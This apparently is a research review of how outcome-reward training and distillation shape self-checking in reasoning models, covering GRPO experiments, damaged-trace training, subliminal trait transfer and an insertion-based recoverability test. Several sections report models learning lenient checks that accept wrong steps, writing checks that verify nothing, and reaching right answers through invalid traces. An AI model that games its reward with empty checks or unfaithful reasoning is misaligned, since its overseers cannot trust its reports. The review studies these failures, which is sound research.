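The most direct test of how an outcome reward affects checking comes from Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025). In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, they trained very small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The models had 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and used no natural language. They labelled each step right or wrong after writing it, and had to retry any step they labelled wrong.

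The models first learned to solve problems from worked examples. They then learned to check, using correct labels from a rule-based program. Finally, Yu and colleagues applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Because a program could judge every step, the team could measure two kinds of checking error exactly. In a false rejection, the model marks a correct step as wrong, and in a false acceptance, it marks a wrong step as correct. A model that accepts every step would approve an error such as "6 × 14 = 74".

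Reinforcement learning mostly reduced false rejections while increasing false acceptances. The rate of false rejections fell by more than 5 percentage points in 25 comparisons, and the rate of false acceptances rose in 20 of these. For example, when the 16-million-parameter model was tested on hard multiplication problems with a single label per step, its false rejections fell from 13.9% to 1.1%, while its false acceptances rose from 1.4% to 9.3%. In another version, which labelled each part of a step separately, false acceptances rose from 2.5% to 25.2%. Final answers still became more accurate, by 4.4 points in the first version and 1.4 in the second. Both kinds of error fell together only on easy problems or when false rejections were already rare.

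Yu and colleagues explain this by the cost of retrying. Let n be the number of steps a problem needs, μ the probability that the model proposes a right step, e₋ the rate of false rejections and e₊ the rate of false acceptances. In a simplified version of the task, the expected number of attempted steps before a correct solution is

> T = n / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

The denominator is the chance that the model accepts an attempted step. A strict checker accepts fewer steps, so it needs more attempts, but the number of attempts during training is limited.

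To see how much this can matter, suppose a problem needs ten steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. The table compares a strict checker, a lenient one and no checker.

| Checker | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted | Success, unlimited attempts | Success, at most 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 10% | 70% | 5% |
| Lenient | 5% | 40% | 37% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 100% | 11% | 11% |

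The strict checker is best by far with unlimited attempts, but with only 12, the lenient checker earns the most reward and the strict one does worse than no checker. An outcome reward can therefore favour a checker that misses more errors, even without a chance correlation between checks and right answers. Yu and colleagues add that a model can easily learn to be more lenient, since this takes only a small adjustment in its output layer.

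Another version of the models could leave the check empty, which made it possible to measure how often they checked when checking was optional. The result depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 1.25, GRPO made the 4- and 16-million-parameter models check much more often, and for the 4-million model the increase was largest on hard multiplication problems. At a temperature of 1, the 4-million model still rarely checked. The smallest model gained little from checking, and GRPO didn't make it check much more often even at the higher temperature.

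In a further experiment, the team replaced the 4-million-parameter model's own labels with correct ones, then introduced errors at fixed rates. In every case, they labeled 10% of wrong steps as right. The share of steps the model chose to check rose to 59.8% during training when they also labeled 10% of right steps as wrong, but fell to 0.0% when they raised that rate to 40%.

This last result counts against the idea that outcome rewards encourage checking for its own sake, since the model stopped using checks that caused too many retries. But the experiment didn't include a check that accepts everything. Such a check never causes a retry, so reinforcement learning may leave it in place.

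Broadly, reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent without reducing verification errors, but Yu and colleagues measured the frequency of checks in models that could skip them and error rates in models that had to check every step. Checks became more frequent only when the sampling temperature was high and the model could benefit from checking. The kinds of verification errors also changed.

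These models also differ greatly from a model like R1. Yu and colleagues taught theirs to check before reinforcement learning began, so the experiment shows how an outcome reward changes an existing habit. In a language model, a written check doesn't automatically trigger a retry, so a false rejection may do less harm. The team says it has yet to examine whether the findings transfer to language models. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence that an outcome reward can weaken checks while raising accuracy.

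### Changing the reward

If rewarding only the final answer causes ineffective checks, rewarding good steps as well should make those checks less common. Li and Ng tried such a reward, as did Sun and colleagues, but neither team counted checks.

In Li and Ng's Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), an automatic checker compares each sentence of a trace with passages from Wikipedia and scores it 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The average score is part of the reward for the whole attempt. To address the problem of shared credit, FSPO also adjusts the advantage of individual sentences. If a trace has a positive advantage but one sentence contradicts the evidence, FSPO reverses the sign for that sentence, so training discourages it. It also reverses the sign for a supported sentence in a trace with a negative advantage, so training encourages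 that sentence.

They trained three models on about 2,000 factual questions with evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems, for which they used ordinary GRPO. The first three columns of results below show the percentage of factual questions answered truthfully or correctly, and the last shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems.

| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA (Chinese) | MATH-500 |
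|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but any reinforcement learning on the same questions would have produced some of them. A comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same data is more informative, and Li and Ng report one as training curves for the first model. FSPO stayed ahead on both HaluEval and MATH-500, and its reasoning scored higher for factuality at about the same length. This is fairly good evidence that crediting individual sentences reduces false statements.

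However, FSPO has little effect on checks. Li and Ng give "Wait" and "Aha" as examples of text that is neutral to the evidence, and neutral sentences keep the advantage of the whole trace. FSPO therefore reinforces an empty "Wait, let me check" in a successful trace, as GRPO does. It would also reinforce a check that merely repeats a supported fact, even in a failed trace.

Sun and colleagues' alternative, GRPO-R, is closer to the question because it rewards steps according to the reasoning score, their measure of how much a model's late layers change its predictions. The shaped reward for step k is

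> r̄_k = r_k + S_k − S_(k+1)

where r_k is the ordinary reward, which is zero until the last step, and S_k is the step's reasoning score after a limit on high values. GRPO-R credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves the final reward plus S_k, apart from a later standardisation. A step in a successful trace thus gets more credit if its score is high.

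The limit is supposed to stop the model from being rewarded for overthinking, but Sun and colleagues describe it in two ways. A score above the threshold counts as zero in the main text but as the threshold value in the appendix. The extreme spikes that they link to spurious verification would get no bonus under the first rule and the largest possible bonus under the second, so it is unclear whether GRPO-R discouraged the behaviour it was meant to correct.

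They trained two models on 2,000 mathematics problems. One was DeepSeek's smallest student, for which they report these accuracies:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.788 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| GPQA diamond | 0.354 | 0.359 | 0.414 |
| GPQA main | 0.333 | 0.335 | 0.371 |
| GPQA extended | 0.339 | 0.359 | 0.357 |

GRPO-R's lead on AIME 2024, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is one problem out of 30. Its largest gain is on the science questions of GPQA diamond, but it did slightly worse than GRPO on the extended set, which includes all the diamond questions. A reliable gain on the diamond questions should have been partly visible there. With the second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO-R equalled GRPO on the diamond set and beat it on the other four tests.

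Sun and colleagues judged GRPO-R only by accuracy, although they could have used their definition of a spike to count spurious checks before and after training. Without that count, we can't tell whether any improvement came from better checks, better first attempts or something else. Ordinary GRPO also left the student's accuracy almost unchanged or slightly higher, so this experiment showed no visible harm from the outcome reward for GRPO-R to correct.

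Pan and colleagues warn that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the algorithm, data and sampling method. Both comparisons with GRPO avoid much of this problem by training the same model on the same data, but neither measures ineffective checking.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Models also write some checks without any reinforcement learning. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had only been pretrained, on 500 mathematics problems. It reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of cases. In one example, a numbered solution included a step headed "Reconsider". DeepSeek's student of the same size reconsidered its reasoning in almost every case.

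Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pretrained model rarely reflected because its reasoning seldom reached a point that called for reflection. They gave it reasoning written by the student, cut off just before the word "wait", and let it continue. It reflected in 18.6% of these cases.

They also found that both models' internal states differed depending on whether reflection followed. They used this difference to construct a direction that they could add to or subtract from a model's internal states. Adding it raised accuracy by up to 12% on their tests, and subtracting it shortened the output by more than 32% without a significant loss of accuracy.

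Some of the reflection behind the 18.6% figure may have been imitation, because the inserted text was in the student's conversational style and a pretrained model is good at continuing a text in the style it starts in. The figure also doesn't show whether reflection changed the model's chance of a right answer, because Zhu and colleagues counted only whether the model reflected.

Their results make it unlikely that an outcome reward creates checking from nothing. It more likely strengthens a habit the model already has, which would fit the growth in checking words during R1-Zero's training. Hu and colleagues describe supporting research in which base models that already verified and backtracked gained from reinforcement learning, while models without these habits gained little.

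This weakens Sun and colleagues' claim only if it means that the reward is the original source of checks. Their hypothesis could still hold if the reward just makes ineffective checks more common. Pretraining also seems unable to explain how often the distilled models write checks, given the gap between 0.6% and nearly 100%. But this comparison can't show what the reward contributed, because the distilled models learned to write checks by imitation.

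### Whether outcome rewards favour sound reasoning

A stronger objection is that rewarding right answers may improve the reasoning that leads to them, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues. The GRPO formula partly supports this. If sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, sound traces will have positive advantages more often, and training will on average make sound reasoning more likely. In the eight-trace example, sound reasoning would have a lasting correlation with right answers, which random checks lack.

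The paper addresses a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. One common measure, Pass@K, counts a question as solved if at least one of K attempts has the right answer. Hu and colleagues describe research in which the untrained model caught up with the trained one on this measure when K was large, which suggested that training had only made existing abilities easier to reach. But Pass@K also credits right answers that come from bad reasoning, so the paper proposes CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct.

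It applies both measures to Qwen2.5-32B and to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, on five sets of mathematics problems. Manual inspection confirmed that the original model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, so comparing only answers can understate what training has improved. The theory behind the argument covers the questions used in training and, according to the paper, doesn't guarantee the same effect elsewhere.

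The paper used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from a later version of R1, to judge whether each trace was correct. The model judged each trace several times, and the paper reports results for counting a trace as correct when at least one, a majority, or all of the judgements were favourable. Repeating the judgement reduces random errors, but not errors that the model makes every time. If distilled models tend to miss persuasive mistakes, this one may have missed them too.

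Even with a perfect judge, a trace could pass this test and still be full of ineffective checks. If a model multiplies 6 by 14 correctly and then repeats the multiplication three times, every step is sound. The evidence for better reasoning is therefore compatible with more useless checking. That evidence is harder to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' more serious claim, that the reward trains models to replace correct steps with wrong ones. A check that does this lowers the chance of a reward, so GRPO should discourage it on average, unless it has some other advantage.

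Two surveys from 2026 do not settle the question. Hu and colleagues report both the view that reflection prevents reasoning from breaking down and the view that it is mostly superficial. Pan and colleagues attribute unreliable reasoning to optimising an imperfect substitute for reasoning quality, but their literature search ended in April 2025, before most of the work described here. A more decisive test would be to take saved versions of one large model from different points in its reinforcement learning, resample their answers before and after each check, and measure whether the share of checks that help rises or falls during training.

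## What a student learns from a teacher's traces

Even if an outcome reward makes a teacher write more ineffective checks, smaller models will do the same only if they learn it from the teacher's traces. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would learn everything in the traces, including the errors, but real students learn some parts much more easily than others. The wording of a check seems to be one of the easiest parts to learn.

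### The distillation loss

Ordinary distillation minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up how unexpected each token of the teacher's text is to the student:

> L = −[ log p(y_1 | q) + log p(y_2 | q, y_1) + … + log p(y_T | q, y_1, …, y_(T−1)) ]

Here q is the question, y_1 to y_T are the tokens of the trace and the answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to each token given everything before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 1, and adds more the lower the probability.

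Suppose a teacher's trace contains this passage:

> 120 × 1/4 = 40. Wait, 120 × 1/4 = 30.

The table below uses invented probabilities for a student that is good at arithmetic and seldom writes "Wait". For simplicity, each number counts as one token. The last column, 1 − p, shows how strongly training on the example pushes up the student's internal score for the token.

| Teacher's token | Student's probability (p) | Loss (−log p) | Push (1 − p) |
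|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Wait | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slip and the word "Wait" change the student most, while the correction changes it very little because the student already knew the product. To leave tokens such as 40 out of the loss, developers first have to find them.

One passage with a multiplication error won't make the student bad at multiplication, because other traces contain similar calculations done correctly. Across a large dataset, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 2% of such calculations in the traces are wrong, an ideal imitator also gets 2% wrong, and it corrects its errors as often as the teacher does in the traces. With unlimited capacity and data, a student would therefore copy the teacher's errors, its ability to catch them and the wording of its checks.

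A real student has limited capacity, and when nearly all the checks in the traces confirm the earlier result, it learns to write checks but can lower its loss only slightly by learning to catch errors. Suppose that 2% of the checks find an error and the rest confirm the earlier result, which is roughly in line with what Kang and colleagues observed after a model's first answer. A student that can't tell right steps from wrong ones can still predict a confirmation with 98% confidence every time. Its average loss on the outcome of a check is then 0.10 nats, so perfect error detection would lower the loss by only 0.10 nats per check in a trace of several thousand tokens. If a quarter of the checks found an error, perfect detection would lower it by 0.56 nats per check.

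### What the answer filter changes

An example with invented figures can show how keeping only traces with correct answers affects the checking that a student sees. Suppose a teacher produces 1,000 traces, 300 of which contain one slip each, and catches 200 of those slips. Of the 100 it misses, 80 lead to a wrong answer and 20 don't affect the answer. All the other traces end with the correct answer.

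| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 1,000 | 920 |
| Slips caught | 200 | 200 |
| Slips missed | 100 | 20 |
| Share of slips caught | 67% | 91% |

The filter makes the teacher look much better at checking than it is, but only by discarding failures, so the student sees the same 200 corrections as before.

This matters most for errors that the teacher is bad at catching. Suppose that 100 of the 300 slips are misreadings of the question. The teacher catches 20 and misses 80, and 64 of the missed ones lead to wrong answers. Filtering removes those 64, which raises the share of misreadings caught from 20% to 56%, but only 20 of the 920 remaining traces show how to catch a misreading.

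A large teacher rarely makes some of the mistakes that a small model often makes, so its traces contain few corrections of them. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem. When the teacher's style differs from the student's, small deviations add up over a long trace, and the student ends up in situations that never occurred in its training data. The paper proposes selecting correct traces that the student could plausibly have written itself.

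Some evidence supports the assumption that most uncaught errors make the final answer wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that errors early in a trace typically carry through to the end. However, its error analysis covers 601 traces with wrong final answers, so it can't show how often an uncaught error leaves the final answer correct.

On hard problems, a filter that keeps traces with correct answers may let through many faulty ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on grade-school mathematics problems whose traces a program can verify. The model had learned only from valid traces, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of its correct answers came with invalid ones. If a teacher produced invalid traces at the same rate, nearly a third of the traces the filter kept on such problems would contain an error.

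### Training on damaged traces

If students learned mainly from the content of each step, errors in the traces should greatly harm their performance. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, then trained fresh copies of the same student on traces damaged in different ways.

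Some alterations changed the content within steps. In others, the team deleted steps, shuffled them or replaced them with steps from other traces. For these, a language model first split each trace into steps, starting a new one at each reflection, backtrack or other change of direction. The team left the written solution after the reasoning intact. The table shows the average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

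| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and its content hardly does. Their extreme cases support this, except for the one with no correct digits left. The results are less clear for milder damage. When they altered only a third of the steps, accuracy was between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers or 70% random digits. There is also no common scale for comparing a shuffled step with a wrong digit.

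Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. One of the four tests, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has only 30 problems but makes up a quarter of the average. Three of its problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that the student lost when it learned from traces with wrong answers.

The loss probably explains the sudden collapse between 70% and 100% random digits. When random digits from 0 to 9 replace 70% of the originals, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the replaced 70%), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A student that matches these frequencies still assigns the correct digit by far the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student learns to write nonsense.

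Li and colleagues didn't test mistakes that a teacher makes regularly, which limits what their experiment shows about errors passing from teacher to student. Such mistakes give the student a pattern to learn, while random errors partly cancel out in training because they have no pattern. Their student was also good at mathematics from the start, scoring 84.8% on MATH500, so it didn't need the traces to learn arithmetic.

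*Shape of Thought* (2025) also reports that training on a stronger model's traces can improve a student more than training on correct human-written solutions, even if all the traces end in wrong answers. This may be because a language model's text is closer to what the student would write. A trace with a wrong answer may also consist mostly of sound steps. Filtering out traces with wrong answers seems to matter less for a student's accuracy than one might expect.

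### Wording without benefit

The student trained on shuffled steps provides the clearest example of copied wording that serves no purpose. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider, and it referred to earlier calculations that didn't exist. It wrote longer responses and used more words like "Wait" than the student trained on intact traces, but it was no more accurate than before training.

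Deleting two thirds of the steps had a similar effect. The student used reconsidering words 45 times as often as the original model and wrote nine times as much, but its accuracy fell from 56.7% to 53.5%. A student trained on traces with these words removed still kept about two thirds of the gain from training.

The benefit may still depend on reflection. Li and colleagues argue that students need examples of dead ends and how to recover from them, because training on the written solutions alone made the model worse. But deleting all the reasoning also removes every calculation and new approach. It makes the traces much shorter too, and the team acknowledges that this length difference could be the cause. Deleting only the checks would test the role of reflection more directly.

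Students need few traces to learn this style. About 16,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised the same model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and programming problems from 54.2% to 69.4%, and 7,000 traces from QwQ worked about as well as 17,000. Training could also leave the original weights unchanged and adjust only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

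So few examples can't teach a model much mathematics and more likely get it to use abilities it already has. On one set of olympiad problems, the trained model did about as well as the original model would have with 2 to 16 attempts and a perfect judge to pick the best. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, gained very little from the same kind of training. By the same reasoning, a few thousand traces should be enough to teach the wording of checks, but those checks will catch errors only if the student can already recognise them.

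### Traces that belong to other problems

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and paired each problem with a trace from a different problem. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Each trace lists the squares the algorithm considered and their estimated costs, so a program can check every step.

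After training on 500,000 mazes with solutions only, the model solved 10.0% of new mazes of the same type. It solved 79.9% when the training data also included correct traces, and 83.3% when the traces came from unrelated mazes, although none of the traces it then wrote was valid. On a second type of maze, which had loops, it solved 89.1% after training with unrelated traces and 56.2% after training with correct ones.

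This seems to contradict the results for inserted steps, where material from other problems made the student perform worse than it did without training. One difference is that Valmeekam and colleagues swapped whole traces, so each one was still coherent, whereas the inserted steps broke up the reasoning. With coherent traces, the student could learn to write a plausible search and ignore its content when giving the answer. The experiments also differ in almost every other way, including the size of the student, the amount of data and whether the student had any prior training.

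Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the proportion grew. But when Li and colleagues damaged more of each trace, their student got steadily worse. Coherence within each trace is therefore more likely to explain both results.

These experiments show that a trace can raise accuracy without being sound reasoning about the problem. However, the A* traces used for the mazes are very different from those of a large reasoning model, since they contain no language and no passages presented as checks. The team did repeat the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and reports largely consistent results.

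They also found that invalid reasoning can arise without any errors in the training data. They trained a model on 50,000 correct traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On problems that needed traces in that range, 87.9% of its correct solutions came with a valid trace. On problems that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved 16.2%, and only 51.8% of those solutions came with a valid trace. A distilled model's faulty steps may therefore not come from its teacher's mistakes.

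Reinforcement learning didn't reliably make the traces more valid. The team applied GRPO with a reward for correct solutions to the model trained on mazes with loops. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, this share rose slightly on new mazes of the same type.

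*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* comes closer to the question of useless steps by training models on traces that were valid but not minimal, meaning they included calculations the answer didn't need. This substantially changed how minimal the models' own solutions were. Models also sometimes kept calculations suited to the original question when asked for a different quantity in the same problem. An unneeded calculation isn't the same as an ineffective check, but both add nothing to the answer, and students appear to learn such steps from their training data.

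According to the paper, an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally, since what it writes may not faithfully record how it reached the answer. Likewise, a written check that verifies nothing doesn't prove that the model was unable to detect the error.

### A student that stopped reconsidering

In most studies, distillation adds checks to a model that rarely wrote them, but in one chemistry study it removed them. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. The teacher, a large open model called Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions.

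They counted phrases such as "wait", "let me reconsider" and "alternatively" from a list that they had fixed in advance:

| Source of the text | Phrases per 1,000 tokens | Traces with at least one phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 11.9 | 100% |
| Teacher's traces | 0.23 | 10.6% |
| Student after distillation | 0.27 | 12.6% |

The student had written these phrases constantly, and training on traces that lacked them almost eliminated the habit. This is strong evidence that students copy the frequency of checking phrases in their training data. It also shows that whether distillation spreads checks depends on the traces.

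However, the traces may not represent how Kimi K3 normally reasons. The prompt asked for a concise trace with fixed headings, and it included the correct product, so there was little need to reconsider anything. Aneesh and colleagues mention both possible causes but didn't separate their effects. Their list of phrases is also only a surface measure, and they haven't compared it with human judgements.

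The student learned the task despite losing the phrases. Its accuracy rose from 1.2% to 31.0%, and a larger student trained on the same traces reached 79.0%, above the teacher's 57.4% (though the teacher had no training on this dataset). The checks that Qwen3-8B wrote before training had evidently helped little in chemistry. But no student was trained on traces with working checks, so we can't tell whether such traces would have been better.

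The team then tried to bring reconsideration back with a prompt. When they told the 8-billion-parameter student to consider alternatives and look for mistakes, the phrases became 2.4 times as frequent, but accuracy hardly changed. In a separate test, they returned the student's answer and said it was wrong, whether or not it was. The student gave up 31.0% of its correct answers and fixed only 6.3% of its wrong ones. When they only asked it to review its work, it gave up 5.7% of its correct answers and fixed 1.3% of its wrong ones.

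The student can write as if it were reconsidering, but its second answer depends more on what it has just read than on the chemistry. Its unprompted revisions look somewhat better. About 8% of traces contained a change from one chemical structure to another. Of these changes, 16.8% arrived at the correct product and 4.0% moved away from it. Most of the rest were between two structures, neither of which was the final product, and included ordinary reaction intermediates.

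Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that the student cannot judge when and how to revise because its training data rarely showed such judgment. Qwen3-8B may have been equally poor at revising its chemistry before distillation, and they report no test of this.

The traces could also pass on factual errors. One trace that the team reproduces misidentifies which nitrogen atom in a molecule takes part in the reaction. The rest of the trace and the final product are correct, so a filter that checks only answers wouldn't have removed it. The team doesn't report whether the student later made the same mistake.

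### Copying length but not effort

To check its work usefully, a model must put effort where it is needed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies whether distilled models adjust the length of their reasoning to a problem's difficulty. The first Chinese phrase in the title refers to someone who tries to copy another city's way of walking, fails, and forgets his own, and the second describes a student who surpasses the teacher.

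The study compared 14 models: DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, six students distilled from R1, and six ordinary models similar to the students' base models. The problems included arithmetic, logic and everyday judgements about causes, and earlier experiments had recorded how long people took to solve them. For each model, the study correlated the logarithm of trace length with the logarithm of human response time. A high correlation means that the model writes more on problems that take people longer.

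The correlation between length and difficulty was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 on average for the ordinary models and 0.34 for the students. The students wrote about as much as R1 on average, but they distributed the extra text differently. Distillation seems to have passed on the teacher's typical length but weakened the models' earlier link between length and difficulty.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also claim that distillation multiplies a model's output length by about 2.44, however hard the problem. They got this figure by comparing students with ordinary models on average tokens divided by accuracy, but averages can't show that the factor is the same for easy and hard problems. A constant factor would also contradict their main result. It would add the same amount to the logarithm of every length and leave the correlation unchanged, but the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.34.

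Other evidence shows that students can write more on harder problems. The student that Li and colleagues trained on intact QwQ traces wrote an average of 3,972 tokens on MATH500 and 15,902 on the much harder 2024 mathematics examination, while the original model wrote 684 and 825. The student also used more reconsidering words on the examination, about 16 per 1,000 tokens compared with 11 on MATH500. These figures compare whole sets of competition problems, whereas the correlations compare individual problems that are mostly easy for a language model. Students may adjust to broad differences in difficulty but not to finer ones. Human response time is also an imperfect measure of what is difficult for a model.

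The 2025 paper on Marco-o1 v2, a reasoning model from Alibaba, reported that small models trained on long traces inherited a tendency to overthink.

Hu, Peng and colleagues argue that their result arises because supervised training gives a student identical updates for empty filler and for crucial steps, whereas reinforcement learning preserves long reasoning only where it helps to reach the answer. Supervised training does give each token the same weight in the loss, but the updates differ, as in the example with 40 and 30, because they depend on the probability the student already gave each token. The contrast with reinforcement learning is also overstated, since GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The difference is that in reinforcement learning, a habit that lowers the model's accuracy can also lower its reward.

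### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, students copied things that were visible in the traces. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a student can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything besides numbers and train a student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

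The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explained this theoretically. If the two start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student to reproduce the teacher's output on any data also moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have changed. This can affect the student's behaviour on unrelated questions.

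Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer between small language models doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students named the target animal with a higher probability than every comparison student did. Among these, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of training data differed, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model.

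Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the model. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually also when the instructions at the start of the conversation differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues observed it when training all the weights, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity.

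Abilities can pass in this way too, though less completely. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. After training on these answers, a student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The team also tried predicting the four numbers that a small random neural network produces, a skill that, unlike letter counting, was new to the model. A student trained on the teacher's text learned to answer with four numbers, which the model had almost never done before, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average. It learned part of the skill only when training also used the teacher's probabilities for other possible tokens.

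None of these experiments tested checking. The traces contain checks openly, so ordinary imitation explains why students write them, without a hidden channel. Subliminal transfer is unlikely to explain much about DeepSeek's students, because they were Qwen and Llama models with a different origin from their teacher.

It could matter more when developers try to remove a bad habit by editing the traces. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the original experiments transmitted traits through code and reasoning traces as well as numbers. If teacher and student share a base model, deleting every useless check from the traces might not fully remove the student's tendency to write them. The same could apply to a model that learns from its own output, as the chemistry student did later in its training.

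## Whether distilled models catch errors placed in their reasoning

To test whether a distilled model catches mistakes, researchers can stop it partway through a problem it can solve, add misleading text to its reasoning trace and let it continue. Every trace then contains something to catch, unlike many of the model's ordinary traces. The final answer shows whether the model recovered, which a count of checking phrases can't show.

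In the tile example, a tester would stop the trace after "Six boxes at 14 dollars come to", insert the wrong total, "74 dollars", and let the model continue. Recoverability is the share of such cases in which the model still gives the right final answer, which is 16 here.

### The recoverability test

Li and Goyal (2026), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, which first appeared in October 2025, compared 15 open models in this way. Their test has four steps:

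1. Choose a question that the model answers correctly on its own.
2. Cut the model's trace for that question at the very start, or 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through.
3. Add the words "Wait. Let me think" on a new line, followed by the first fifth of the model's own trace for a different question.
4. Let the model continue, and compare its final answer with the right answer to the original question.

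If the model continues the inserted reasoning, it will answer the wrong question, so nobody has to judge whether the inserted text contains an error.

Li and Goyal illustrate the test with the equation x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, whose solution is 5. The inserted text is the start of a calculation of the maximum age of a sample that carbon-14 dating can measure. The model continues with "Wait. Let me check my calculation", goes back to the half-life of carbon-14, and answers 350 years. A count of checking phrases would include this check, although it misses the real mistake, which is that the inserted reasoning is about a different problem.

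The main comparison covers 200 mathematics questions that all 15 models had solved in eight out of eight attempts. The score without any insertion is therefore 100%, and the questions must be fairly easy. The table shows the percentage of right answers after the insertion, along with each model's average on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Training | Benchmarks | Recovery, insertion at the start | Recovery, all positions |
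|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 47.5 | 44.0 | 60.6 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 48.5 | 73.5 |
| R1-Llama-8B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 54.1 | 65.5 | 81.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 21.0 | 69.8 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Imitation of QwQ-32B | 59.2 | 89.0 | 95.2 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Imitation of QwQ-32B | 72.1 | 81.5 | 85.6 |
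| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation of larger Qwen3 models | 59.9 | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation of larger Qwen3 models | 79.1 | 71.0 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Imitation of larger Qwen3 models | 81.1 | 68.0 | 87.8 |
| LIMO-32B | Imitation, 817 examples | 67.3 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
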